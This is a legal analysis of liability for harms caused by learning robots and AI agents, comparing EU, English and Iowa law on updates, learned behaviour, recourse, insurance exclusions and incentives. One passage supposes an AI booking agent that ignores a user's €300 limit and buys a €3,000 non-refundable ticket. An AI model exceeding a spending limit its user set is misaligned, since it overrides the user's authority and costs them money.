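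Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic data are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The presumption in Article 10(2) for failing to disclose does not depend on intent, so it is more useful to a family facing a company that was merely careless.

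Claimants also have a duty to preserve evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a driver's claim about an airbag because the car's owner had it repaired before General Motors had a chance to inspect it. A family that throws away the robot, or lets it download another update, could face a similar argument.

American courts also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, without identifying the defect. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) allows this if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and the accident was not caused solely by something else. But the defect must have existed at sale, and that is in dispute when a robot worked well for two years and then learned something dangerous.

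### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal crash in Florida shows how much can depend on a car's data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control, collision warnings and help with staying in lane, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

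The claimants accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Tesla had repeatedly denied having this evidence until a forensic expert working for the claimants recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. With the recovered data, the claimants could show the jury what the car had recorded. Few families could pay for that kind of forensic work unless a lawyer advanced the cost.

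The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant, so Tesla owes about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

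Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation challenges only the punitive damages and stresses that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if calculated on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

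The claimants in *Benavides* attacked Autopilot's design, Tesla's warnings and the way the company promoted the system, and the Chamber's brief opposes a duty to fit "non-standard automotive features". The case is useful evidence about records and who controls them, but not about how a jury would treat a product that had changed its own behaviour, because it did not depend on anything the car learned after sale. Reconstructing an accident involving such a product would also require the software's earlier versions and whatever it had learned.

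### The Law Commission's risk-sharing proposal

English claimants can obtain broad disclosure, but the 1987 Act gives them no equivalent of Article 10. In *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022), a Scottish appeal about a hip implant, the patient argued that initial evidence of a defect should be enough unless the manufacturer rebutted it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) notes that this would have partly reversed the burden of proof. The UK Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. He still had to prove the defect, and the statistical evidence did not show that the implant was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

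The Law Commission has acknowledged that claimants may face significant difficulty proving defect and causation, particularly in complex technical cases. In October 2026 it provisionally proposed a rebuttable presumption of defect, together with a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". This wording seems narrower than the EU's "excessive" difficulties, because cases involving machine learning may soon be too common to count as exceptional.

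The outline of the proposals gives no formula for sharing the risk. One option is to award damages in proportion to the probability that the claimant is right. If there were a 40% chance that a defect caused a £100,000 loss, the claimant would receive £40,000, whereas the ordinary rule would award nothing. At 60%, the claimant would receive £60,000 instead of the full £100,000.

English law took a related approach in *Barker v Corus* (2006). The House of Lords made employers who had exposed workers to asbestos pay only for their share of the risk, because nobody could tell which exposure had caused the workers' mesothelioma, a cancer. Within months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma because victims would have lost part of their compensation whenever one of their employers was insolvent.

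## How the loss is divided and what victims cannot recover

Suppose the family proves that a software defect made the cleaning robot break their child's wrist, and the loss comes to €60,000. An American company makes the robot, a firm in Paris supplies the AI model that recognises obstacles, and an importer in Rotterdam brought the robot into the EU. Each may argue that another should pay.

### Joint and several liability in the EU

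Under Article 12 of the 2024 Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect the whole €60,000 from any one of them, but no more than €60,000 in total. The importer can be one of these companies because the European Parliament and Council wanted injured people to have an enforceable claim when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

| Company | When the family can claim from it |
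|---|---|
| The robot's manufacturer | The robot was defective, including because of a component integrated within the manufacturer's control |
| The supplier of the AI model | The model was itself defective and made the robot defective |
| The importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A firm that stores and ships the robot | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
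| A shop | No liable company in the EU can be identified, and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request |
| An online marketplace | The same as for a shop, but only if consumers would think that the marketplace was the seller or controlled the seller |
| A business that modified the robot | It made a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied the robot again |

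These companies will not always be liable together. The model's supplier has a defence if the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the problem, for instance if the manufacturer fed the model blurred images from a cheap camera. If a refurbisher's unauthorised software caused the accident, the refurbisher is liable, and the original manufacturer can usually argue that the defect arose later. Both would be liable if a flaw in the original design and a fault in the new software together caused the accident.

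### Recourse and contracts between companies

A company that has paid the family can recover money from the other liable companies, which is called recourse. Article 14 leaves the shares to national law. Under Germany's 1989 Act, they depend mainly on how far each company caused the damage, while English courts set the shares they find just and equitable. If a court held the model's supplier 70% responsible and the robot's manufacturer 30%, an importer that had paid €60,000 could recover €42,000 from the supplier and €18,000 from the manufacturer. If the supplier were bankrupt, the other companies, not the family, would bear its share.

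A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree to give up its right of recourse against that firm, and Article 12(2) makes the agreement effective. The firm must have been small when it placed the software on the market, which under the EU's definition means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large company cannot qualify through a small subsidiary.

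The waiver does not affect the family, who can still sue the small firm directly. It is also a rather poor fit for software that keeps changing. A start-up with 40 employees in 2027 might have 4,000 by 2030, when it releases a faulty update to the same model. The waiver still protects the company if the update is part of the original component, but not if it is a new component, because the company is by then too big to qualify. The directive does not settle which of these an update is.

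Larger companies will want similar agreements to waive recourse. Article 12(2) is better read as guaranteeing that option for small firms in every EU country and leaving other agreements to national law. Article 15 supports this reading because its ban on contract terms and national laws that limit liability applies only "in relation to the injured person". One could argue instead that only small firms can benefit, because Article 12(2) would be pointless if any company could waive recourse.

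A robot manufacturer would therefore be wise to negotiate who pays if a supplier suddenly changes its model. Standard terms may not help. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its promise to compensate business customers to claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless someone has modified the output, but they add no such promise for physical injuries.

### American states that divide liability by fault

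American courts traditionally used joint and several liability too, but since the 1980s many states have limited or abolished it. Florida abolished it for most claims in 2006, so each defendant pays only its own percentage. In Texas, a defendant generally pays the whole loss only if it was more than 50% responsible.

In California, defendants remain jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. However, in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that this limit does not protect companies that are strictly liable for supplying the same defective product. The robot's manufacturer and the shop that sold it could therefore each be liable to the family for the full amount, including compensation for pain and suffering.

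In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which was decided under Florida law, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation, besides punitive damages. The driver was responsible for the rest, about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer whose defective car contributed to such a crash would owe the bystanders the full compensation and would have to try to recover the driver's share itself. European courts usually award much less for similar injuries, so the comparison concerns only how the loss is shared.

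### When the owner refuses an update

Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented or lessened the harm.

How much compensation the owner loses may depend on when the defect arose. Suppose the robot always had trouble detecting feet, the company offered a repair in March, and the owner ignored the offer and tripped over the robot in June. The later-defect defence fails because the defect existed at sale, so the company has to argue that the owner was partly at fault. If the court put 30% of the blame on the owner, it would reduce a €20,000 award to €14,000.

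Suppose the robot was secure when sold, but criminals later found a way to take over its motors, and the owner ignored a security update that would have stopped them. As the text is written, the company could use the later-defect defence and pay nothing, because it had supplied the update.

Refusing an update is not always negligent. A notice that mentions only "bug fixes and improvements" gives the owner little reason to hurry, unlike one warning that the robot may not detect small children. An owner may also reasonably hesitate if the previous update made the robot worse, or if the new one would remove a feature they paid for.

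On the text of Article 13(2), the parents' carelessness should not reduce the toddler's award. The article refers only to the fault of the injured person and of people for whom that person is responsible. The toddler could not have installed anything and is not responsible for its parents. The company might still seek a contribution from the parents under national law.

England's 1987 Act also lets courts reduce damages for the claimant's own fault. Most American states do the same, but many deny all compensation if the claimant's share of the fault is above a certain level. Since 2023, a person in Florida who is more than 50% responsible for their own injury recovers nothing, even in a product liability claim. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still reject a negligence claim if the claimant was careless at all.

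### Why a hacker's attack does not reduce the award

If a hacker drives the robot into the child and a defect also caused the damage, the hacker's act does not reduce the company's liability under Article 13(1), even if the hacker deserves most of the blame. Hackers are often impossible to find, so a rule that assigned 80% of the loss to the hacker would usually leave the family without that money. The family must still prove a defect, so the company owes nothing if the robot was as secure as people could reasonably expect and an extraordinary attack defeated it.

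### Losses that stay with the victim

Only people can claim under the directive, so a company cannot use it to recover its own losses. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so distress caused by a chatbot is not enough on its own. The directive drops the 1985 Directive's €500 threshold for property damage and does not let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability, as Germany did at €85 million.

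Compensation covers financial losses that result from such damage, including the wages a parent loses while caring for the injured child, if national law allows the parent to claim. It does not cover pure financial loss, where nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. It also excludes damage to the robot itself, so an owner whose robot destroys itself has to rely on consumer sales law or a guarantee.

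The rules for property and data can divide a single accident. Suppose the robot knocks a laptop into a bath:

- The owner can claim for the laptop if they used it privately at least some of the time, but not if they used it only for work.
- The owner can claim for lost family photographs, unless they can restore them free of charge from a backup.
- The owner cannot claim for lost work files, even if they also used them privately.

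Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. If an update makes a tenant-screening program reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, they may have a claim against the landlord under equality law, but not against the developer under the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation provides a separate right to compensation for privacy violations. Recital 24 excludes these harms only "by themselves", so someone who developed diagnosed depression after their medical records leaked could argue that the depression is a personal injury. The claimant would still have to show that a defect caused it.

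Someone injured after the expiry period also has no claim under the directive. If they sue in negligence instead, they may have to prove carelessness that happened more than ten years earlier.

England's 1987 Act is narrower in some respects. It excludes property damage of £275 or less and covers only property mainly for private use. American law generally excludes pure financial loss from product liability too. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that when a product damages only itself, the claim falls under contract law.

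### When an AI agent loses money

The exclusion of financial loss is especially important for AI agents, which can spend a customer's money. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a €300 flight, and after an overnight update it ignores the limit and buys a non-refundable ticket for €3,000. Nobody is hurt and no data is lost, so the directive gives the customer no claim, and they have to seek a remedy under the contract.

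Those contracts mostly leave the loss with the customer. OpenAI's terms for dots, its personal agents, make users responsible for the agents' actions and for "transactions made on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agents and report errors to their bank or payment provider. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, written mainly for business use, go further by making the customer solely responsible for the agent's actions, whether or not the customer intended, anticipated or authorised them. The provider accepts liability only for loss caused directly by its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so it would not be liable for a merely careless update.

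Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all actions taken on their behalf. The terms limit the company's total liability to the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, as far as the law permits. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 towards the flight.

Shops and banks are taking similar positions. The *Terms & Conditions* (2026) of Target, an American retailer, treat purchases by an approved agent as authorised by the customer, although if someone disputes a purchase, Target will consider which permissions were in force. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses.

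Consumer law may override some of these terms. EU rules on unfair contract terms protect consumers against clauses that inappropriately exclude their rights when a company performs badly, and other rules require digital services to work as promised. The social network X (2026) made users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf, but acknowledged that its choice of Irish law does not remove mandatory protections in the EU and the UK. A customer could argue that an agent that ignores a spending limit is a faulty service, even if the terms make the customer responsible for its purchases.

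None of these terms can exclude an EU manufacturer's liability to someone a defective agent injures. Companies may still try to pass the cost on to users afterwards. Anthropic's terms, for example, require users to compensate the company for claims arising from their use of its services. Article 15 would not necessarily prevent this if the injured person were not the user, since that person would still receive full compensation, but a court might well consider the clause unfair to a consumer.

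### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Whether a company can pay often depends on its insurance. In the United States, commercial general liability policies usually cover injuries to outsiders. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broad AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts wording for much of the American industry, followed with standard forms that matter more for physical injuries because they exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that insurers have been able to use these forms since January 2026.

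Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. State-licensed ("admitted") insurers offered no replacement cover. The next month, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) reported a similar number. American businesses hold millions of liability policies, so these figures are evidence that the exclusions are in use, but not that most companies have lost their cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, nevertheless expected more insurers to adopt them.

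An AI exclusion in a company's liability insurance can affect robots it sold years ago. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, regardless of when the company sold the product. If the insurer adds the exclusion in January 2027, the company may have no cover for an injury that March, even if it sold the robot in 2025.

The exclusions will also lead to disputes over causation, as Lyons (2026) suggests in *Arising Out of AI?*. If a robot uses a generative model to plan its movements and hits a child, the insurer could say that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the company blames worn brakes. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".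 Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could also leave claims contested, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026).

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

The directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI to do so, together with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not include the insurance requirement in its 2022 proposals, but it must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the directive, by 9 December 2030.

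Britain already has a model in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against the manufacturer. The policy may exclude the insured person's own injuries if they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but may be able to recover the money from the person who neglected the update.

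A similar duty for cleaning robots would spare the family a dispute among the manufacturer, the model's supplier and the importer. It would work only if insurers offered the cover, and the recent exclusions make that less certain.

Article 8(5) of the directive lets EU countries use existing compensation funds or create new ones for victims who fail to obtain compensation because no company is liable or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These funds should preferably not use public money. A country could use one to compensate a child injured by a defect that nobody could have discovered.

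For ordinary accidents, the cost might be small. If 100,000 robots cause five injuries a year, each costing €60,000, a levy of €3 per robot per year would cover the compensation but not administrative costs. A disaster affecting many people at once would require much larger reserves.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks to vaccines and nuclear power for ways to pool such risks. The American vaccine programme compensates injured people without proof of fault, using a tax on each dose. Nuclear operators in the United States buy private insurance and must contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident exceeds their coverage. Tran thinks private insurers can handle AI harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, while catastrophic risks may need the state as a last resort. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies whose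 products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly benefit the public. A levy on the companies would avoid that objection, but a national fund would struggle to collect it from a foreign developer with no business in the country.

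## One injury worked through under EU, English and American law

Applying these rules to one invented accident makes it easier to see where they lead to different results.

In March 2027 a company sells a household robot that tidies rooms and carries laundry. The robot runs on another firm's AI model, learns from its household and receives an update every month. In March 2029 it crosses a landing much too fast and knocks a visitor down the stairs. Her medical costs and lost income come to €200,000. The fall also destroys her €3,000 laptop, which she used only for work.

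The accident could happen in Munich, London or Des Moines, Iowa. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the Restatement (Third)'s definitions of product defects in *Wright v. Brooke Group* (2002). Assume that every company is based in the country of the accident, that the visitor was not careless, and that records show why the robot moved so fast. Assume too that she sues in time, which means within two years in Iowa and usually within three in Germany and England. All sums are in euros and exclude compensation for pain and suffering.

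The table gives the most likely result for five versions of the accident. "Uncertain" marks points that a court could easily decide the other way.

| Version of the accident | 2024 Directive | England | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update made the robot too fast | €200,000 from the manufacturer or the model's supplier, because Article 11(2) removes the later-defect defence | €203,000 in negligence, because the companies tested the update carelessly. Uncertain under the 1987 Act | €203,000 in negligence, for the same reason. Uncertain in strict liability |
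| The robot learned to go too fast | €200,000 from the manufacturer, because it still controlled the learning software | Uncertain. €200,000 if the design was already defective in 2027, or €203,000 if the manufacturer was careless | Uncertain. €203,000 if a reasonable alternative design would have limited the speed |
| A service company fine-tuned the model | €200,000 from the service company, as manufacturer of the fine-tuned model. Uncertain whether the robot's manufacturer is also liable | €203,000 from the service company, if it was careless | €203,000 from the service company, if it was careless |
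| The manufacturer had ended support | Uncertain, but probably €200,000, because the manufacturer left its learning software running | Uncertain. Depends on the design in 2027 or a careless failure to warn | Uncertain. Depends on the design in 2027 or the duty to warn after sale |
| The owner had refused a safety update | €200,000 from the manufacturer, because Article 13(1) disregards the owner's refusal | €203,000 from the owner, if careless. Uncertain whether the manufacturer is also liable | €203,000 from the owner, if mostly to blame. Uncertain how much the manufacturer owes |

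### A faulty update

Suppose the supplier revises its model in February 2029 so that the robot finishes its chores sooner. The manufacturer tests the new version, but not on stairs, and then sends it out.

In Munich, the visitor can claim €200,000 from either company under the 2024 Directive. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe in 2027, because it supplied the update that made the robot dangerous. The directive excludes the laptop, but the visitor may recover the €3,000 for it through a separate claim under German negligence law. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, German courts have generally made the manufacturer of a defective product prove that it was not careless.

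In London, negligence is the visitor's best claim, because a careful company would have tested a faster robot near stairs. A claim under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* is harder, because the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the robot, and a court may not treat a download as a new supply. She could argue instead that the robot was defective from the start because it had no fixed speed limit near stairs. Even if she won that argument, the Act would not cover a laptop she used only for work.

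The position in Des Moines is similar. Negligence covers both the injury and the laptop, while strict liability requires a defect in the original design or a ruling that the update was a new distribution. She may also have trouble suing the model's supplier in strict liability, because American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports that the same online gambling app was classified as a product in one state but not in another.

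### What the visitor receives and who bears the cost

Suppose the German court holds the manufacturer 70% responsible for the faulty update and the supplier 30%. If the visitor collects €200,000 from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can recover €60,000 from the supplier.

| Situation | Visitor receives | Manufacturer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | €200,000 | €140,000 | €60,000 |
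| The supplier is insolvent and pays nothing | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The supplier is insolvent and pays 10% of its debts | €200,000 | €194,000 | €6,000 |
| The supplier is a small firm and the manufacturer has waived recourse | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The manufacturer is insolvent and pays nothing | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

The visitor may not keep the whole sum. Article 5 of the 2024 Directive also lets anyone who has taken over her rights bring the claim. If her health insurer had paid €120,000 of her medical bills and taken over that part of the claim, she would receive €80,000.

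An English court that held both companies liable in negligence would divide the €203,000 the same way, so the manufacturer would pay €142,100 and the supplier €60,900. If the supplier were insolvent, the manufacturer would again bear the full amount.

In Iowa, a defendant owes the claimant's full financial loss only if it bears at least half of the total fault. At 70%, the manufacturer would owe all €203,000 even if the supplier could not pay. If the jury instead assigned the manufacturer 30%, it would normally owe only €60,900. If the supplier were insolvent, the visitor would then lose the other €142,100, unless the judge treated the two companies as a single party, as Iowa law allows.

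### Behaviour the robot learned alone

Suppose instead that no update caused the injury. The landing was usually empty, and over two years the robot learned to cross it quickly because that got the laundry done sooner.

The result in Munich is the same, because the manufacturer supplied the learning software and could still correct it. The development-risk defence should fail, since researchers were already writing in 2016 about cleaning robots that cause damage by hurrying. But the model's supplier may owe nothing. If its model stayed the same and the manufacturer's own software did the learning, the supplier's component was not defective, and the manufacturer would bear the cost alone.

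In London, the visitor has to connect the accident to a defect that existed in 2027 or to later carelessness. She could argue that people were already entitled to expect a learning robot to have a speed limit near stairs. The manufacturer would reply that the robot was sold with safe habits and that its learning system worked well in almost every home. The records that robots sent back to the manufacturer might help her more. If they had shown for months that robots were speeding up near stairs, the manufacturer's failure to act would be strong evidence of negligence.

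In Des Moines, the visitor would have to criticise the robot's design, because proving that it moved carelessly would not be enough. Mindy Duffourc points out, in an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, that the law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products. A fixed speed limit near stairs is a plausible alternative design because it costs little and the robot could still learn everything else. The manufacturer's best reply would be that the robot could not reliably recognise stairs in 2027, or that the limit would have made it too slow to be useful.

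### A service company's fine-tuning

In this version, the owner found the robot too slow and hired a service company, which installed its own fine-tuned copy of the AI model without the manufacturer's permission.

In Munich, the visitor's simpler argument is that the service company manufactured a component of the robot. Under Recital 36 of the 2024 Directive, an injured person should be able to claim from a component's manufacturer if the component is itself a product and was added outside the control of the manufacturer of the whole product. The fine-tuned model is software, so it is a product, and the service company developed it. The more obvious claim is that the service company substantially modified the robot. However, if the General Product Safety Regulation sets the threshold, the change may not count as substantial, because a consumer had it made for their own use.

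The robot's manufacturer should be able to argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The visitor could answer that the manufacturer could still send updates, which counts as control on a literal reading of Article 4(5). If the court accepted that reading, she could claim the full €200,000 from the manufacturer as well.

English courts have long held careless repairers liable to strangers. In *Stennett v Hancock* (1939), part of a lorry's wheel came off after a bad repair and hit a pedestrian, who won her claim against the repairer. A company that made a robot faster without checking how it behaved near stairs would be in much the same position. The manufacturer has a good defence under the 1987 Act, because the robot did not have the dangerous software when the manufacturer supplied it.

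An Iowa court would probably reach the same result in negligence. In both places, the visitor's main problem may be collecting the money. If the service company is a two-person business without insurance and the manufacturer is not liable, joint liability would not help her collect.

### The end of support

Suppose the manufacturer shut down its update service in September 2028, 18 months after the sale, and could not restart it. The robot kept learning, and in January 2029 it began to speed across the landing.

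In Munich, the manufacturer would argue that it lost control in September, so it controlled neither the dangerous habit nor the lack of a correction. The visitor would probably still win, because the manufacturer had supplied the learning software and people would expect a household robot to remain safe for longer than 18 months. She could also argue that the manufacturer should have used its last update to switch off the learning or set a fixed maximum speed. Instead, it left a learning robot in the house that nobody could correct. On this argument, the manufacturer failed to supply the necessary update in September 2028, while it still had control.

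An English court might find the same decision negligent. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), the manufacturer knew that wheels were coming off one of its car models but did not recall the cars or warn their owners, and the court held it liable to people injured in a crash. The visitor would therefore want to know whether the robot's manufacturer had heard of similar incidents before or after it ended support. If the manufacturer had no reason to suspect a danger, she would have to base her claim on the robot's design in 2027.

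Iowa's highest court recognised a duty to warn after sale in *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), a case about a farm cultivator. The difficulty is again what the robot's manufacturer knew, since a company that stops collecting data when it ends support may never learn of the problem. The visitor could argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen the problem before it stopped collecting data.

### A refused safety update

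Suppose the January 2029 update introduced the fault. In February the manufacturer offered a correction and warned that the robot might move too fast near stairs. The owner refused the correction because an earlier update had erased the layout of the house from the robot's memory.

The visitor in Munich still receives €200,000 from the manufacturer. Its January update caused the defect, and under Article 13(1) a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the owner under German law.

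The visitor would be worse off if the robot had not been defective and a hacker had made it speed up after the owner refused a security update. The later-defect defence would then defeat her claim under the directive, although she had no say in the refusal.

In London, the owner's refusal might protect the manufacturer even though the manufacturer's update caused the fault. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a splinter from a badly hardened chisel injured a worker. The chisel's manufacturer was not liable because the worker's employer had kept the chisel in use after learning it was dangerous. The robot's manufacturer would compare the owner to that employer. The visitor could reply that a vague notification gives less warning than seeing a tool break, and that the manufacturer could have slowed every robot down until its owner installed the correction. She should also sue the owner, whose home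 insurance may cover injuries to guests.

An Iowa jury could divide fault between the manufacturer and the owner if both were parties to the case. If it assigned 40% to the manufacturer and 60% to the owner, the manufacturer would owe €81,200, while the owner would be liable for the full €203,000. The visitor could recover the full amount if the owner or the owner's insurer could pay, but she could not collect more than that in total.

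### If the visitor were the owner

None of the three systems requires the injured person to have bought the robot. Which?'s *Consumer Protection Act 1987* explains that anyone who suffers damage from a defect can claim under the English Act.

Being the owner would matter most if she had refused the update herself. If a German court put 40% of the blame on her, it could reduce the €200,000 to €120,000, or to €80,000 at 60%. An Iowa court would award €121,800 if she were 40% to blame, but nothing at 60%, because she would then be more at fault than the manufacturer. An English court would also reduce her compensation, unless her refusal defeated the claim altogether. She might also lose part of her compensation in the fine-tuning case if she had asked for a faster robot after hearing that the change was risky.

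An owner would also have agreed to the manufacturer's terms. Those terms cannot limit the manufacturer's liability for her injury under the directive or the 1987 Act, and section 18 of the Restatement (Third) has a similar rule for injuries caused by new products. In Iowa, however, the terms might require her to take her claim to private arbitration instead of a jury. A visitor who never accepted the terms could normally go to court.

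An injured owner can collect evidence more easily than an injured visitor. The owner has the robot, the app and its update history, and in the EU can request the robot's data under the Data Act. The visitor needs the owner's help or a court order. An owner who refused a safety update has good reason not to help, because the same records could make the owner liable.

### Where the three systems part

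The three legal systems differ most over dangers that arise after sale. In Munich, the visitor can win without knowing whether an update or the robot's own learning made it too fast, because the manufacturer controlled both. In London and Des Moines, she would have to examine the testing in 2029 if an update was the cause, or the design in 2027 if the cause was learning. If she didn't know which it was, she would have to pay experts to investigate both.

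This advantage is new even in Munich. If the company had sold the robot in November 2026, the 1985 Directive would normally apply, and the manufacturer could use the later-defect defence there too. England may move in the same direction, since the Law Commission also proposes to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. Any reform would come after this robot goes on sale.

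The three legal systems also differ on whether the visitor has to prove carelessness. Carelessness was easy to prove with the faulty update because nobody had tested it near stairs. Suppose instead that the companies had tested it on 500 staircases and reasonably missed a rare fault. The manufacturer would still be liable in Munich if existing methods could have revealed the fault. In London, the negligence claim would probably fail, leaving the visitor with the doubtful claim under the 1987 Act. In Des Moines, she would need to prove a defect in the original design or persuade the court to treat the update as a new product.

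The directive gives the visitor her strongest claim for the injury but nothing for the laptop, because it is used only for work. Negligence law in London or Des Moines covers both. If the laptop were occasionally used privately, the directive would cover it, but the 1987 Act still would not. The Law Commission has proposed extending compensation to mixed-use property, which would still exclude a laptop used only for work.

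In Munich and London, the visitor can usually collect her damages first and leave the liable companies to settle their shares afterwards. In Des Moines, each company's share of fault can determine how much she receives. If the model's supplier were insolvent, the manufacturer would owe her €203,000 if the jury found it 50% at fault, but normally only €99,470 if the jury found it 49% at fault.

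## What each liability rule rewards manufacturers for doing

Companies know the liability rules before an accident happens and can plan around them. A robot maker has more reason to test its updates if it expects to pay for their faults than if it expects courts to excuse every fault that arises after sale, although it may worry about its reputation even then. Economists therefore compare liability rules by how companies respond to them, as well as by who pays.

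### The economic model of accidents

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is r(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is x + r(x)h, and the best level of precaution minimizes this sum. Some accidents usually still happen at that level, because further precautions tend to cost more and prevent less.

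A company considers its own costs, which may be lower than the costs to society. In this model, a liability rule works well if the company bears the costs its choices create.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) centres on the distinction between how carefully a company acts and how much it sells. Even carefully made robots occasionally hurt someone, so 20,000 of them cause about twice as many injuries as 10,000. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the company was careful, but hardly ever whether it should have sold fewer robots. Strict liability affects sales as well as care, because the company has to cover the cost of injuries in its price.

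### One fleet under three rules

Suppose a company has 10,000 cleaning robots in people's homes, and changes in their behaviour after sale lead to eight injuries a year, each costing €50,000. For €150,000 a year, the company could monitor the robots' records and correct dangerous behaviour early, which would cut the injuries to three. Monitoring is worthwhile because it would reduce the total annual cost from €400,000 to €300,000, including the cost of the monitoring itself.

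| Rule | Company's yearly cost without monitoring | Company's yearly cost with monitoring | What the company does | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for anything that arises after sale | €0 | €150,000 | Does not monitor | €400,000 |
| Strict liability | €400,000 | €300,000 | Monitors | €0 |
| Negligence | €400,000 | €150,000 | Monitors | €150,000 |

Leaving negligence aside, a manufacturer that can always use the later-defect defence would save nothing by spending €150,000 on monitoring, because it owes nothing for later changes. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every injury, so its costs match society's and it monitors.

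The negligence figures assume that a court would consider it careless not to monitor. Monitoring would have prevented five of the eight injuries. If nobody can tell which five, each victim has a 62.5% chance of being one of them, which is enough to win in England, so a company that doesn't monitor pays all eight. Monitoring is cheaper because a company that does it pays nobody, but the three people its robots still injure bear €150,000 themselves.

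The two rules also lead to different prices. If competition keeps prices close to costs, strict liability adds €30 a year to the price of each robot, for monitoring and compensation. Negligence adds only the cost of monitoring, so each robot is €15 a year too cheap. Under negligence, a household willing to pay an extra €20 a year would buy one, although the robot adds €30 a year to society's costs.

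The low price matters less if the victims are the buyers and they know the risk, because they would then count the missing €15 themselves when deciding whether to buy. But Shavell shows that buyers who underestimate the risk buy too much under negligence, and an injured visitor had no part in the purchase. Buyers are especially likely to underestimate the risk of a product that keeps changing, because future versions of its software have no accident record.

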